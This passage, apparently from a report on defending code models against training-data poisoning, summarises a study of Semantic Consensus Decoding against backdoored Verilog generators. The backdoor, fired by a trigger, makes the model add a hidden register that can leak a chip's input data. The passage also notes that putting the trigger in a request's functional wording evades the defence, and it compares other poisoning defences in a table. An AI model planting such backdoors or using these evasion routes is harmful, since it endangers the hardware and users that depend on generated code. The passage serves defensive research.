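
### Semantic Consensus Decoding for Verilog

Tests are weaker still when the planted flaw leaves a program's results unchanged. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (February 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues proposed a defence against such flaws in Verilog. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on about 12,000 circuit descriptions and designs, 5 percent of them poisoned. When a request contained a trigger, the models added a hidden register that stored a copy of the circuit's input. The circuit still gave the right outputs, so it passed every test, but the stored data might leak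 from the finished chip.

The defence assumes that an attacker will hide the trigger in words that do not affect what the circuit does. A request for "an efficient 4-bit shift register", for example, contains one word about style and several about function. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters removes the words about style. The main model then scores every possible next token twice, once for the full request and once for the shortened one, and combines the two sets of scores:

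combined = short + *e*^(−β*D*) × (full − short).

*D* is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, and β, normally 1.5, sets the strength of the defence. If removing the words barely changes the scores, *D* is close to zero and the model uses the full request. If removing them changes the scores a lot, as it would with a trigger, the model relies on the shortened request.

The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over three models and three types of trigger. The alternative defences are rewording the request with GPT-5 and removing the five most suspicious tokens from it.

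| Defence | VerilogEval | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 93 |
| Rewording the request | 23.9 | 13.3 |
| Removing five tokens | 60.3 | 11.9 |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The paper's sensitivity analysis gives 2.6 percent for the same setting on ResBench, a small discrepancy that does not change the ranking. The defence also worked when the team varied the poisoning rate for one model. It reduced the attack success rate from 46 to 1.5 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and from 97 to 4.7 percent at a poisoning rate of 10 percent.

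The defended models solved at least as many benchmark tasks as models trained on clean data. The largest gain, from 35 to 44 percent for CodeLlama on VerilogEval, is doubtful because several of that model's scores do not correspond to a whole number of the benchmark's 156 tasks. The team may have scored the model on only some of them. The other two models gained 0.2 and 3 points. The defence adds little computation, about 1.5 seconds for 512 tokens on one consumer graphics card.

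Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that making a trigger stronger cannot overcome the defence. If a trigger raises the score of the malicious code by Δ and *D* is about equal to Δ, the remaining increase is Δ*e*^(−βΔ), which never exceeds 1/(β*e*), or about 0.25. But *D* averages over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger changed the score of only one token among 100,000, *D* would be about Δ/316, and an increase of 10 points would keep 95 percent of its strength. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the defence than the proof.

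The team accepts that an attacker could put the trigger in the functional part of a request, where the small model would keep it. As an extreme remedy, they tried using the circuit's name and its list of inputs and outputs instead of the written description. This stopped every attack on the model they tested, but cut the share of tasks the model solved from 46 to 17 percent.

Semantic Consensus Decoding doesn't protect against a false belief, because there is no trigger to remove. A model that has learned a wrong rule about Verilog will apply it to both the full request and the shortened one, so *D* stays near zero and the error remains. The method would also need a new extraction model for each field. For the Verilog one, two experienced engineers annotated 100 examples, which GPT-4o then used as a guide for annotating thousands more. A small library might not have enough users to supply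 the examples or the engineers.

### Cost, evidence and performance on rare subjects

| Defence | Main cost | Evidence | When genuine documents are few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filters | Little computing | Tested on Poison Fountain, with poor results | May remove more genuine pages than planted ones |
| Duplicate removal | One comparison of the whole dataset | Well measured on code, but not as a defence | Stops copies, but may also thin out genuine pages |
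| Outlier detectors | A trained model and many false alarms | Several tests, with poor results | Weakest here |
| Provenance records | Continuous record-keeping | Sound cryptography, but no measured effect on poisoning | Work for a single page, but do not show that it is true |
| Corroboration | Finding independent sources | Mostly reasoning | Discards true facts |
| Priority for official documentation | Verifying the maintainer | Mostly reasoning | Strong unless someone compromises the source |
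| Compiling and tests | Computing and people's time | Long use in software engineering | Work if the real library is available |
| Scanning a finished model | About an hour per scan | Strong for three known vulnerabilities | Needs to know which answer is wrong |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | A second calculation and an extraction model | Strong for three types of trigger in Verilog | Works in Verilog, but not against false beliefs |

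The defences with the best test results mostly address backdoors or well-known vulnerabilities. Defences that involve asking the maintainer or checking the library itself are more promising against a false default in an obscure library, though they have had less testing against planted documents. They also take less work when the subject is smaller. A person could compare all 40 pages about Thinlib with its source code in an afternoon, while 40,000 pages about Widelib would need an automatic tool.

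Someone still has to decide that checking Thinlib is worth an afternoon's work. A company that trains on hundreds of thousands of little-used libraries cannot check each one by hand, and few of its customers would notice a mistake in any particular one. Comparing documentation with code automatically would spread the effort over many libraries, but it works only for facts that a program can read from the code, such as names, arguments and simple defaults. Whether a setting is safe often depends on the application, so a developer would still need the maintainer's advice about that.
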